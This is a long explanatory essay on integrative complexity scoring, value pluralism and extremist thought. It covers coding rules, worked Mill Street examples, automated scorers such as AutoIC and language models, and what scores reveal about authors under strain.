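# Integrative Complexity, Value Pluralism and Extremist Thought

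## Value monism, value pluralism and the study of how people reason

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text distinguishes competing considerations and connects them, whatever position it takes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have scored speeches, letters and books, partly to find out whether political extremists reason more simply than moderates. The research also bears on an old dispute in moral philosophy over whether there is one basic value or several. According to one psychological theory, people who hold several conflicting values have to reason in more complex ways. If so, the score might also help to show that an artificial intelligence system's values are narrowing towards a single one.

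Suppose a town council proposes to close a shopping street to cars. One resident supports the plan because children's safety comes first. Cars hit children on that street, closing it would stop this, and that settles the question for him. His neighbour also supports the plan. She expects it to make children safer but also to drive away some of the shops' customers. She thinks a car park round the corner would bring most of them back, and that fewer injuries are worth losing the rest.

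The two views have the same content, meaning what each resident wants, but differ in the structure of their reasoning. In the handbook chapter *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), three psychologists who developed the method, divide structure into differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate dimension of an issue or perspective on it. Integration means stating how these relate, for example by a trade-off or a shared cause. Integration requires differentiation, but people fairly often differentiate without integrating, as a resident would who mentioned safety and trade and then stopped. The neighbour did both, and so could an opponent of the plan who thought the injuries were rare and the shops were close to ruin. *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, a 2004 University of British Columbia web page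 about his work there, describes the score as a measure of intellectual style that ignores the contents of a person's thoughts.

The first resident may care a good deal about the shops but leave them out because he thinks the case is clear without them, so we can't conclude that he cares about one thing and his neighbour about two. To find out whether people's writing reflects their values, we need evidence and a definition of what it is to have one value or several.

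### One basic value or several

Value monism is the view that one basic value settles every choice, while value pluralism holds that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) uses as its standard example of a monist the utilitarian who holds that only pleasure matters in itself, so that friendship and knowledge are good only as far as they contribute to it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross was a pluralist who thought people have several basic duties with no single principle underlying them. By extension, an agent counts as a monist if one value determines all its choices, whatever theory it professes.

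It can be hard to tell whether someone recognises one value or several. Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, and a monist can agree, provided that they are all good for the same underlying reason. A monist may even recommend thinking like a pluralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who constantly aims at the best overall consequences may miss them for that reason, and so may do better with a decision procedure that handles several apparent values. The neighbour in the example could be a strict hedonist who cares about injuries and lost trade only because both mean unhappiness. A pluralist theory can also be mistaken for a monist one. "Well-being" sounds like one value, but it may be shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case a theory that recognises only well-being is monist in name only.

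Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, gave pluralism its best-known defence. In a 1988 address in The New York Review of Books, he traced monism to three assumptions: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together into a single whole. Berlin thought that the third assumption fails for values. Liberty and equality are both ultimate ends, yet "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". One person can also hold both strict justice and mercy as ultimate and face a case that does not allow both, without either value being false. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, had earlier described monism as "faith in a single criterion" and blamed it for a great deal of political killing.

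Isaiah Berlin's pluralism went further than the claim that there are several basic values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he also denied that values share a common currency or that any one value always takes priority over another. Other pluralists disagree. James Griffin argued that people can rank different goods on one scale, by their worth to a life, without there being one "super-value" that all the goods contain. Ruth Chang distinguished two ideas that are often confused. Values are incommensurable if they lack a common unit, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" holds between them. The first does not imply the second. The basic definition of pluralism is compatible with any of these positions.

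One argument for value pluralism, made by Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, is that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option she gave up. That regret would be odd if the option offered only less of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replied that monists can explain regret too. If I can give ten units of pleasure to you or five to someone else, I should give the ten to you, but I can still regret that the other person gets none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an impasse. Hurka has found a real loss, but a monist who cares only about the quantity of pleasure cannot call it a moral loss, which is what Stocker and Williams had in mind.

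Critics have often taken pluralism for relativism. Berlin illustrated relativism with a remark about taste, "I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne", which leaves nothing more to say. He thought there was more to say about values, which are many but not infinitely many, and that a person with enough imagination can see why someone would live by values she rejects. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral pluralism* (1998) makes a similar distinction, in that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano were unconvinced, and Berlin did leave himself open to their criticism by describing values as both human creations and objective without quite explaining how they could be both. That is a difficulty for Berlin more than for pluralism, because how many basic values there are is a separate question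 from whether they hold independently of anyone's opinion.

Tolerance of other people's views is also a separate matter. A monist can defend it by arguing that tolerant societies are happier, and a pluralist can refuse it, as Berlin did when he allowed no compromise over slavery or ritual murder. Pluralism and tolerance may still be connected. Berlin's editor Henry Hardy, in *Miscellaneous fragments, mostly on pluralism*, argues that pluralism entails some toleration, namely enough freedom for people to choose their own path, without giving up universal moral standards. John Gray, by contrast, accepts pluralism and concludes that it undermines liberalism's claim to be right for every society. In any case, we can't tell from the neighbour's willingness to weigh safety against trade whether she would let her opponents speak.

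### Four ways to value two goods

Some arithmetic helps to show how loosely choices and values can fit together. Take two goods, x and y (safety and trade will do), and four agents:

- The first agent counts only x.
- The second puts x first and looks at y only to break a tie.
- The third counts both in proportion to their amounts, so that an option's score is x + y.
- The fourth counts both with diminishing returns: each extra unit of a good adds less than the unit before it. Square roots behave like this, so let its score be √x + √y.

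Each agent must choose between option A, which gives 100 of x and none of y, and option B, which gives 49 of each.

| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only x counts | 100 | 49 | A |
| x first, y breaks ties | 100 of x | 49 of x (no tie, so y is idle) | A |
| Both, in proportion | 100 + 0 = 100 | 49 + 49 = 98 | A |
| Both, with diminishing returns | 10 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 | B |

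Three agents choose A, and two of them care about y. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell the three apart, but more choices would help. If B gave 51 of each good, the third agent would switch to B, because its total would be 102 against A's 100, and the first two would still choose A. To separate the first agent from the second, the observer needs a choice between options that tie in x. If the options are 100 of x alone and 100 of x plus one unit of y, the first agent is indifferent and the second takes the extra y.

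The agents differ in their exchange rate between values, which is how much of one value an agent requires in return for giving up a unit of another. The first and second agents would not give up a unit of x for any amount of y. The third always trades one for one. The fourth agent's rate depends on what it already has. With 100 units of x and no y, it would give up a unit of x for about 0.0025 of a unit of y. With 49 units of each, it would require slightly more than one unit of y. With 100 units of y and one unit of x, it would require 21 more units of y to give up that last unit of x, because √1 + √100 = 11 and it takes 121 units of y to reach 11 without any x.

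All four agents have coherent preferences, meaning that they never contradict themselves by, say, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first, third and fourth agents avoid such cycles because they rank options by assigning each one a number. The second agent ranks options as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second, which also rules out cycles. Coherence therefore does not show monism, since an agent's choices can be perfectly consistent whether they rest on one value or two.

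An extreme choice does not show monism either. The third agent gives x and y the same weight but still chooses A, which has no y, because A's total is higher by two. Diminishing returns make mixed options more attractive but do not guarantee that an agent will choose them. Even the fourth agent would turn down B if it were offered 225 of x and no y, for a score of 15.

Monists can also appeal to diminishing returns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose x is beauty and y is knowledge, and both matter only because they produce pleasure, with each additional unit producing less than the last. A hedonist who values them this way could make the same choices as the fourth agent in every case. We can therefore infer from an agent's choices that it responds to two goods, but not that the two goods are basic.

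Berlin would have disliked this way of modelling values. He said that grading all values on one scale turns moral decision into something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform", and the third and fourth agents decide in more or less that way. The second follows the sort of fixed priority rule that he rejected. A pluralist of Berlin's kind might weigh liberty against equality differently from case to case, or be unable to rank some pairs of options. Such gaps are not contradictions, but they do mean that the four agents are simplified models of people with values, useful for seeing what does and does not follow from a choice.

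### The study of complex reasoning

Psychologists began by studying the words people use to explain what they think, and only later turned to values. Suedfeld and colleagues trace this work back to George Kelly's 1955 personal construct theory, which describes the categories each person uses to interpret the world. In 1961 Harvey, Hunt and Schroder proposed that children normally develop through four stages of increasing complexity. They thought that different kinds of child-rearing fostered each stage, and that a person could get stuck at any of the first three. Their stages mixed structure with content, so a person's stage depended on what she thought as well as how she organized it.

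Schroder, Driver and Streufert dropped the stages in 1967. They treated complexity as a continuum, paid less attention to childhood, and asked how the complexity of a person's thinking relates to the task at hand. Researchers at the time usually relied on a test in which people wrote a few short paragraphs from set openings. In 1976 Suedfeld and Rank applied the 1 to 7 scale to archival material, which let researchers study people who would not cooperate or had died. Philip Tetlock used the method in 1979 to test the theory of groupthink, which attributes some bad decisions to the pressure for agreement inside close-knit groups. During the 1980s he applied the method to political ideology and to conflict between values, which connects the psychology to the philosophers' dispute.

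Early researchers regarded complexity as a fairly stable trait, something like an ability. In their later work on integrative complexity, Suedfeld and Tetlock mostly set aside whether complexity is a stable trait and studied the complexity a person shows in a particular situation, which can change with fatigue, stress, the audience, or the prospect of having to justify oneself. A low score on one speech is therefore weak evidence about how the speaker thinks in general. A low score is also not the same as closed-mindedness. Psychologists already had measures of authoritarianism and dogmatism, which depend partly on what a person believes, and Suedfeld and colleagues report that complexity correlates only weakly with these traits.

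"Extremist" also needs care, because it covers two groups that only partly overlap. Ideological extremism is holding a position far from the political centre, which does not imply support for violence. Violent extremism is supporting or using violence for an ideological cause. Someone who wants to abolish private property but campaigns for it only at elections is an ideological extremist but not a violent one. Someone who plants bombs for a degree of regional self-government that half the voters also want is a violent extremist with a fairly ordinary goal. Neither definition depends on how many values a person holds, and as the third agent above shows, someone can weigh two things and still end up far from the centre. Studies of speeches by radical members of parliament bear on ideological extremism and studies of statements by armed groups bear on violent extremism, so applying a result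 from one to the other requires further evidence.

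## How integrative complexity is scored, by hand and by machine

To measure integrative complexity, psychologists take a random sample of paragraphs from what someone has said or written, score each one with a whole number from 1 to 7, and average the scores. Trained people's scores are the standard, but training and scoring are both slow, so researchers have also written programs to reproduce those scores. So far, the programs' scores agree with human scores only moderately well.

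### From a text to a number

Suppose a historian wants to compare a prime minister's reasoning before and during a crisis. She collects his speeches and letters from both periods and lists the passages that coders can score. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, define a scorable unit as a stretch of text about one idea. This is usually a paragraph, though coders may split a long one or join several short ones. Coders exclude quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks, as well as pure description, which contains no opinion to score.

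She decides in advance how many paragraphs to take from each period, at least five, and draws them at random so that she can't pick out the striking ones. Then she removes, as far as she can, names, dates and anything else that might reveal the period, and gives the paragraphs to coders who score them blind. A coder who knew that a speech came from the week before a war might expect to find simple reasoning in it. Blind scoring may not solve this completely, and Suedfeld and colleagues accepted in 1992 that a coder's knowledge of the history, or reaction to the opinions in the text, might affect the scores. In later tests, Suedfeld and colleagues found no significant difference between coders who knew the background and coders who didn't.

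To qualify, coders score test paragraphs and must usually reach a correlation of at least .85 with an expert's scores. They traditionally trained at workshops lasting from several days to two weeks. UBC's *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page* lets them learn at home instead, with the manual, practice paragraphs, explanations of the correct scores and a standard test. In a real study, they must reach .85 again, this time with another coder who has independently scored the same material.

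Finally, the historian averages the scores for each period. If the five paragraphs from before the crisis score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the mean is 2. Five scores of 2 would give the same mean, but in that case the prime minister would never have set out two considerations clearly. If a speaker's paragraphs typically score about a point away from his average, the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of 5), so a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 could easily be due to chance. Studies with many speakers or many occasions can detect smaller differences.

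In the early researchers' paragraph completion test, people continue set openings such as "When I am criticized…" or "Rules…". The early versions allowed a minute or two for each, and Suedfeld and colleagues report that in most studies the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2. They now recommend up to ten minutes. People generally score higher when they have had time to plan, and higher in writing than in interviews. Scores also vary with the topic. When people take the test twice, their two sets of scores correlate in the .80s or .90s if the openings are about the same area of life, but only in the .40s to .70s if they are about different areas. A fair comparison between two people therefore needs similar topics, a similar medium and similar time to prepare. Language seems to matter less, since scores for official English translations from five European languages did not differ significantly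 from scores for the originals.

### The seven levels

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992) defines levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 in full and treats levels 2, 4 and 6 as transitional. A text gets an even score when it only hints at what the next level up requires.

| Score | What the coder finds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One dimension or perspective, with no sign of another |
| 2 | A hint of another, such as a qualification or an exception |
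| 3 | Two or more, clearly distinguished, with no connection between them |
| 4 | Two or more, with a connection implied |
| 5 | Two or more, with a connection stated |
| 6 | Stated connections, with a general principle behind them implied |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how the connections work and where they stop holding |

The lower part of the scale measures differentiation and the upper part measures integration, because a writer needs at least two considerations before she can connect them. Differentiation alone can score no higher than 3, so someone who lists ten separate considerations gets a 3, while someone who states two and explains how they are related gets a 5.

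Suppose that the shopping street the council wants to close to cars is called Mill Street, and that four residents write in about it. This letter would score 1:

> The council must close Mill Street to cars now. Children get knocked down there every year, and nobody with any decency could vote to let that go on.

The writer judges the plan on one dimension, children's safety. He mentions people who disagree, but only to call them indecent, and a perspective counts towards the score only if the writer treats it as legitimate. If he had added that there might have to be exceptions, he would have scored 2.

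A second resident scores 3:

> Closing Mill Street would make it much safer for children walking to school. On the other hand, half the shops' customers come by car, and some shops would not survive without them.

She takes both safety and trade seriously but doesn't say how much of one she would give up for the other, or whether they affect each other. She could also mention noise, bus routes and the view of the church and still score 3.

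The next letter scores 5:

> We can't have the safest possible Mill Street and the busiest possible shops. Every hour we close the street to cars protects some children and costs the shops some trade. If we closed it only while children walk to and from school, we would prevent most of the accidents and the shops would lose few sales, and I think that is a fair exchange.

This writer states the trade-off, says what makes it better or worse, and uses it to choose a policy. If he had written only that school-hours closing "ought to suit parents and shopkeepers", the reader would have to work out the connection, and a coder would probably score the passage 4.

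A 7 requires a principle that covers the trade-off itself:

> How customers reach the shops determines whether safety conflicts with trade. Most of ours drive, so for now each hour of closure helps children and hurts shopkeepers, and we have to strike a balance. In a town where most people walk, closing the street would help both. But how people travel depends partly on us. Safe streets encourage walking, and good shops give people somewhere to walk to. We should start with school hours and extend the closure as more customers come on foot, because each hour will then hurt shopkeepers less.

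The writer uses one principle about how customers travel to explain why the third resident's trade-off exists and where it would disappear. She also recognises that the closure changes the travel habits that determine its cost. A strict coder might still give the passage a 6 because she could have spelled out the principle more fully.

A high score doesn't require compromise, because showing that two aims go together also counts as integration. Suedfeld and colleagues illustrate a score of 5 with a passage arguing that action on global warming would be good for both jobs and the environment. Their example of a 7 comes from a speaker who expects a discussion to help his party understand "the economic laws of socialism". The passage would still score a 7 even if he understood nothing about economics.

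Length and learning don't raise the score either. Here is a fifth resident, who is against the plan:

> The pedestrianisation of Mill Street would be an act of commercial vandalism without precedent in the history of this borough. Since the granting of the market charter in 1284, the unimpeded passage of vehicles, from the ox-cart to the carrier's wagon and from the wagon to the motor van, has been the indispensable foundation of our prosperity. The turnpike brought the corn merchants, the corn merchants brought the banks, and the banks built the arcade that visitors so justly admire. Remove the traffic and the customers will inevitably vanish; when the customers vanish, the shops will close; and when the shops close, the town will die. Every competent authority on urban commerce has recognised this elementary truth.

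He scores 1 because he considers only trade and allows only one view of it, even though he recounts events in order and then predicts a causal chain. Words such as "inevitably" and claims that every authority agrees are content flags, the manual's term for phrases that often accompany a particular score. "On the other hand" is a flag for a 3. Coders may treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for any score.

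UBC's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* explain the scores of 80 practice paragraphs and show the mistakes beginners tend to make. Many of the explanations concern texts that look more complex than they are. A list of reasons for one opinion usually doesn't count as differentiation, nor does a change over time, a cliché such as "just and lasting peace", or an opposing view that the writer raises only to reject. One-way cause and effect doesn't count as integration. An elegant final sentence can also lead scorers to give a 4 to a text that deserves a 3. Scorers can also underrate a text. One text seems to deserve a 1, but its writer calls a situation both "hopeless" and "highly explosive", which UBC counts as two distinct judgements, enough for a 3.

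Experts sometimes disagree about a paragraph's score. One practice paragraph had an official score of 3 for years, until people at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at an overall scheme and that 4 was also acceptable. Another has an official score of "4 or 5". These disputes tend to be about whether a writer has stated something or only implied it, and two coders can have quite a few of them even when their scores correlate at .85.

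The seven scores are also not evenly spaced. Moving from 2 to 3 means making a distinction clearer, whereas moving from 3 to 4 means starting to do something new. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (Robertson, Aiello and Quercia, 2019) argues for this reason that the scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks texts without measuring the distance between them. Strictly speaking, researchers shouldn't average such scores, but they do, as they do with exam grades. A large difference between two means is unlikely to be due to the spacing alone, though a small one might be.

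### Complexity on one side of an argument

People can reach the same score in two ways that most of us would consider quite different. In 2008 Conway, Thoemmes and colleagues, in *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, separated dialectical complexity, which comes from recognising opposing points of view, from elaborative complexity, which comes from developing several arguments for one point of view. Conway's Cognitive Complexity Lab uses the distinction to work out how much of a text's overall score is due to each. We can see how this works by applying the 1 to 7 scale twice to another letter about Mill Street:

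> If we close the street, more children will be able to walk to school safely. That will take their parents' cars off the other roads, which will make those roads safer and encourage still more children to walk. The shopkeepers have a point too, because some of their customers can't manage without a car.

The writer's arguments for closing the street are about children's safety and traffic in the rest of the town. She develops both and explains how each strengthens the other, so the letter scores 5 for elaborative complexity. She also grants that the shopkeepers have a legitimate objection but doesn't relate it to anything else, so the letter scores 3 for dialectical complexity. The overall score is 5 because she explicitly connects the safety and traffic arguments.

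Without the last sentence, dialectical complexity falls to 1 and the overall score stays at 5, even though the writer no longer acknowledges any case against her. A good campaigner or barrister can easily write this way. We therefore can't tell from the overall score whether a writer has felt torn between conflicting values, and the dialectical part is more useful for studying value pluralism. The two parts can also change differently when people lie, which affects what we can infer about an author from a score.

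Elaborative complexity is hard to distinguish from a list. In UBC's practice sets, a writer who lists reasons for finding an island pleasant scores 2, while another scores 4 for four items that are developed enough to stand as separate components and together imply something further. Coders have to judge whether each argument adds a dimension or just repeats the writer's overall judgment.

### Qualities that resemble complexity

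Early studies found moderate correlations between integrative complexity and IQ, which varied with the test and the people taking it. Later work with university students found only modest correlations with verbal ability, reasoning and inventiveness. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that students are a narrow group. A narrow range of ability tends to make correlations smaller than they would be in the whole population. Still, an intelligent person may write at level 1 because the question seems easy or because she has only five minutes to answer it.

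Complexity has even less to do with readability. The Flesch–Kincaid readability formula rates a text as harder when it has longer sentences and more syllables per word. Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, tested the formula on English and German social media comments that people had already scored for complexity. Its ratings correlated only very weakly with those scores. Longer texts score somewhat higher on average, partly because it takes space to set out two ideas and connect them. Suedfeld and colleagues estimated that text length, sentence length and long words account for a small share of the differences in scores.

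Hedging adds at most one point. A writer who says "I guess" and "it just depends" acknowledges another side without saying what it is, and UBC describes such a paragraph as epitomising a score of 2. Ambivalence can score higher, because someone who is torn over Mill Street may explain very well what she likes and dislikes about the plan, which would give her a 3. To score above 3, she would have to say how her reasons are related. She could do that and remain torn, although the resident who scored 7 had made up her mind.

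A moderate opinion can be argued simply. "Close it on weekdays and open it at weekends, as any sane person can see" is a compromise, but it scores 1. A resident who wanted to ban cars from the whole town could score 7 if she explained how the effects on safety, trade and travel depended on one another. So if studies find that moderates write in more complex ways than extremists, that is a finding about people rather than a result of the scoring rules.

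### Scoring by word list

The scoring manual expresses doubt that a computer could score integrative complexity. It warns that the method "does not rely on simple content-counting rules", whereas most early programs count words.

One popular formula uses LIWC, a commercial dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. It adds the percentages of words in seven categories, including long words, tentative words like "perhaps" and causal words like "because", then subtracts the percentages for certainty words, negations and "exclusive" words like "but". Subtracting exclusive words is odd, since "but" is one of the most common ways to introduce a second consideration, and Robertson and colleagues list it as a sign of differentiation. Because the two groups of researchers use "but" as evidence for opposite conclusions, the word by itself is probably not much use.

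In *Automated Integrative Complexity*, Conway, Conway and colleagues (2014) present AutoIC, a program they designed specifically for this scale. It starts each paragraph at 1 and searches it for more than 3,500 words and phrases, each of which adds points according to how reliably it indicates complexity. "On the other hand" adds two points, bringing the paragraph to 3, because people rarely write it without differentiating. More phrases of the same kind can't raise the score above 3. Higher scores require phrases that suggest integration, such as "proportional to", and the program counts these only if the paragraph has already reached 3 on differentiation, which matches the order of the human scale.

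AutoIC can make mistakes when a phrase appears without the reasoning it usually signals, or the reasoning appears without the phrase. The second resident's letter about Mill Street contains "on the other hand", so AutoIC should score it correctly. If she had left the phrase out, a human coder would still see two considerations, but the program might miss them. The learned opponent of the plan could have gained two points by writing "On the other hand, there are always fools who enjoy a ruined town", even though this is an insult and doesn't weigh a second consideration.

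On the standard coding test, AutoIC's agreement with the official scores was an alpha of .72. Human coders need a correlation of .85 to qualify, but the two figures can't be compared directly because alpha is higher than the correlation for the same data. With two scorers, alpha is roughly 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation. AutoIC's alpha corresponds to a correlation of about .56, and a human coder who just qualified would have an alpha of about .92. Conway and colleagues also compared AutoIC with human scores in nine datasets containing over 1,300 paragraphs and found an average correlation of .46, with an alpha of .62. They described the overlap as "only modest" and thought human scoring would remain useful.

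Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common. AutoIC's scores correlate with human scores at .46, so the two share about 21% of their variation, compared with 72% for two people who correlate at .85. If scores followed bell curves, a program with a correlation of .46 would rank two randomly chosen paragraphs in the same order as a human coder about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 82% for a second coder at .85. Agreement of 65% is too low to justify judging a person by one paragraph.

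Machine scoring is more reliable for comparing large groups of texts, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose that human coders would find one group of texts more complex than another by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A program with a correlation of .46 should find a difference of about 0.23. With 20 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.32, so chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about 0.045, and the difference is five times as large. Errors also cancel out within a long document. AutoIC's correlation with human scores rose to .82 when its developers compared averages for whole documents instead of single paragraphs.

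But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If civil servants write "on the other hand" out of habit and farmers don't, AutoIC will overrate the civil servants, and adding more texts will only make the wrong result look more certain. Before comparing two groups, researchers should have people score a sample from each and check that the program makes the same sort of errors in both.

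Robertson and colleagues tried to capture structure better by adding grammar. Their program looks for 312 features of vocabulary and calculates the proportion of words that belong to each of 45 parts of speech, such as adjectives, adverbs and past-tense verbs. For vocabulary, it records only whether a phrase occurs, because counting occurrences would favour long texts. It learned how to combine these measures from 639 paragraphs that people had scored. On the official 30-paragraph test, it scored 16 paragraphs correctly and AutoIC scored 13 correctly.

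Three paragraphs is a small lead. Robertson and colleagues had also rounded AutoIC's decimal scores down, so that a 2.9 became a 2, yet AutoIC's errors were still smaller on average. Neither program correctly scored any of the five paragraphs above level 4. This is a serious weakness in a measure of integration, since level 5 is where a writer first states a connection. The weakness is partly due to a shortage of examples, because most people rarely write at that level.

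The new program also labelled as complex a Reddit comment that begins "Nonsense" and explains why the other person is wrong about the human windpipe. The comment hardly seems to acknowledge a second legitimate perspective. AutoIC's developers later ran both programs on works of classic philosophy and on Donald Trump's answers in the 2016 presidential debates, expecting the philosophers to score higher. AutoIC scored the philosophers higher in all 153 comparisons, and the newer program did so in 51. The developers had an interest in the result, but telling Kant from a televised debate is an easy test, and a program that fails it is not a good general measure of complexity.

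Dobbrick and colleagues asked why word lists do so badly. Three trained people scored 4,800 comments about religion in public life, in English and German, after reaching an agreement of .85 in a trial. The researchers then relaxed the LIWC formula's assumptions one at a time by accounting for negation and grammar, adapting the formula to the subject matter, and having a program learn how much weight to give each category. Learning the weights made the most difference. A program that learned weights for the dictionary's categories did about as well as deep learning on the full text, with the advantage that researchers could see which categories it relied on.

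### Language models as scorers

A large language model such as GPT-4 can interpret a whole paragraph, including sarcasm and its target, so it should avoid some of the errors of word-list scoring. There is good evidence on related tasks. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) compared several models with expert coders on accounts of a workplace conflict from 347 Canadian and American adults. The coders looked for perspective-taking and the search for a compromise, among other things, which closely resemble differentiation and integration. The best models agreed with the experts at a median kappa of .80, which corrects for chance agreement, and models have improved a great deal since then.

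Even so, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how well a language model's integrative complexity scores agree with those of certified coders. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (June 2026), a study of forecasters, still used AutoIC for its integrative, dialectical and elaborative scores, and listed it under "pre-LLM" methods. Success on related tasks doesn't establish that a model would agree with certified coders. The difference between a 4 and a 5 depends on whether the writer stated the connection between two aims or only implied it, which is harder to judge than whether she looked for a compromise.

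*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested models on descriptions of rituals and found that they did better on features that human coders agreed about. The models' average result was best for singing in unison (.57 on a measure where 1 is perfect), on which the coders agreed almost perfectly, and averaged .31 for features with poor human agreement. If complexity scoring works the same way, models should be fairly reliable at recognising a complexity score of 1 and less reliable at the boundaries between scores that experts still disagree about.

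Agreement among several models does not show that their scores are correct. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), five models from five companies rated the complexity of 44 descriptions of decisions, which is a different quality from the complexity of someone's reasoning. Their agreement was .997 out of a possible 1, but the researchers noted that this showed consistency, not correctness by a human standard. Five models that all mistook length for complexity would also agree closely. Models may not agree as closely on other tasks, since those in the ritual study agreed with one another less than the human coders did.

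A proper test would be fairly cheap. Two certified coders and the model would independently score the same several hundred new paragraphs. The paragraphs have to be new because UBC put its practice sets online with the answers more than twenty years ago, and a model may have learned them in training. They should include plenty of 5s, 6s and 7s, or a model could do well without recognising integration. It would also help to include pairs of letters like the ones about Mill Street, with the same structure and opposite conclusions. If a model gives one side's letters higher scores, it is scoring opinions instead of structure, which blind scoring and two weeks of training are supposed to prevent in people.

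## What a simple or complex text reveals about its author

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only the text. The resident who wrote that nobody with any decency could keep Mill Street open to cars scored 1. To reach a conclusion about him, we have to infer from the letter that he considered only safety when he thought about the street, and then that he generally thinks this way. He may have thought hard about the shops and left them out because he wanted to win. Or he may have considered only safety, because he was tired or has no interest in shops, and reason more carefully about other things.

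Suedfeld and colleagues defend these inferences by arguing that writing comes out of thinking and so reflects some important aspects of it. That seems right, but it supports inferences from high scores better than inferences from low ones. A writer can't explain how a trade-off works without understanding it, or at least copying from someone who does, but he can easily leave out a consideration he knows about.

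Psychologists have explained people's complexity scores by their lasting style, their situation, their audience and the topic. If style were the whole explanation, a person would score about the same everywhere. If the situation mattered most, scores would change with stress or lack of time, in private letters as much as in speeches. If audience has an effect, scores should depend on who will read the text, and if topic does, they should change when the same person writes about something else in the same week.

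### Lasting style and passing strain

Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, wrote in a complex way for most of his adult life. Suedfeld and colleagues report that during the American Civil War his integrative complexity score fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army shrank and weakened. After he decided to surrender, his score rose higher than before and stayed there until he died. A historian who had only the Spotsylvania papers would have taken him for a simple thinker. Lee seems to have had a lasting style that prolonged strain could suppress, though this is only one case, and his subject matter changed along with the strain.

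Some people keep their usual level of complexity under pressure better than others. The Duke of Wellington and the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who both held high office for a very long time, stayed fairly complex during crises in which their colleagues became simpler. This suggests that a stable trait is part of the explanation. Suedfeld has proposed that this trait may be an ability to recognise how much complexity a situation calls for and adapt to it, rather than a fixed level of complexity. Simulations with business executives support this idea, but as of 2003 nobody had tested it on historical documents.

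There is also evidence from people other than generals that strain makes writing simpler. University students wrote more simply when experimenters exposed them to noise, and again as a stressful exam approached. People with little time to write a paragraph tend to write whatever comes to mind most easily and leave out qualifications and alternatives. In simulated decisions, planning became less integrated when people were short of time, when things went badly, or when they had too much or too little information. Novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association also wrote more simply in periods of acute social stress, even about matters unrelated to the crisis. It is hard to see how a wish to make an impression would explain this in novelists.

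Hardship doesn't always have this effect. Men's complexity tends to rise during a personal crisis, such as a divorce or an illness, and to fall back afterwards, while women's doesn't show this change. Suedfeld's explanation, the cognitive manager model, is that people ration mental effort. They put more into problems that are important and difficult, and less when they are exhausted or have too much else to deal with. The model fits a lot of findings, partly because it allows complexity to go either way. To test it, a researcher would have to predict whether a given crisis will make people put in more effort or exhaust them.

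During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the integrative complexity of President Kennedy's inner circle first rose, as his advisers grasped how serious the problem was and weighed solutions, and then fell as their options closed off. It did not fall for John and Robert Kennedy, the only members of the group who knew of a secret agreement to trade Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. They were presumably as tired as everyone else, but they knew of a way out, so the difference may have had more to do with what they knew than with what kind of thinkers they were.

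Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, compared human scoring with Profiler Plus, a program developed by Margaret Hermann that profiles complexity as a stable trait. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and at high levels of complexity the correlation was essentially zero. For statements by Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, before and during the 2008 war with Russia, the human scores closely followed the rise and fall in tension, but the program's scores did not. We would expect this if passing circumstances strongly affect a text's complexity. But the program also used a different method from the human coders, so it may have missed real changes in complexity.

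### Different topics, different scores

Scores on the paragraph completion test correlate only moderately across different areas of life. Scores in one area account for between roughly a fifth and a little over half of the variation in scores in another. That is enough to show that some people write in more complex ways than others, but too little to judge a person's reasoning about one topic, such as abortion, from her reasoning about another, such as parking.

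Leaders vary in the same way. Mikhail Gorbachev was consistently more complex about foreign policy than about the Soviet economy and domestic politics. Israeli prime ministers argued in more complex ways when urging parliament to be conciliatory towards Arab states than when urging it to be tough. Conciliation may have been harder to win support for, or harder to think through.

A careless choice of topics can also mislead researchers who compare groups. Conway's team covered more than 40 topics, including organised religion, loud music and roller coasters, in four studies with over 2,500 participants. According to In-Mind's *Are conservatives really simple-minded?*, conservatives were less complex on some topics and liberals on others, and their overall averages were about the same. A researcher who asked about only two or three of those topics could have concluded that either group was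 less complex.

### Writing for an audience

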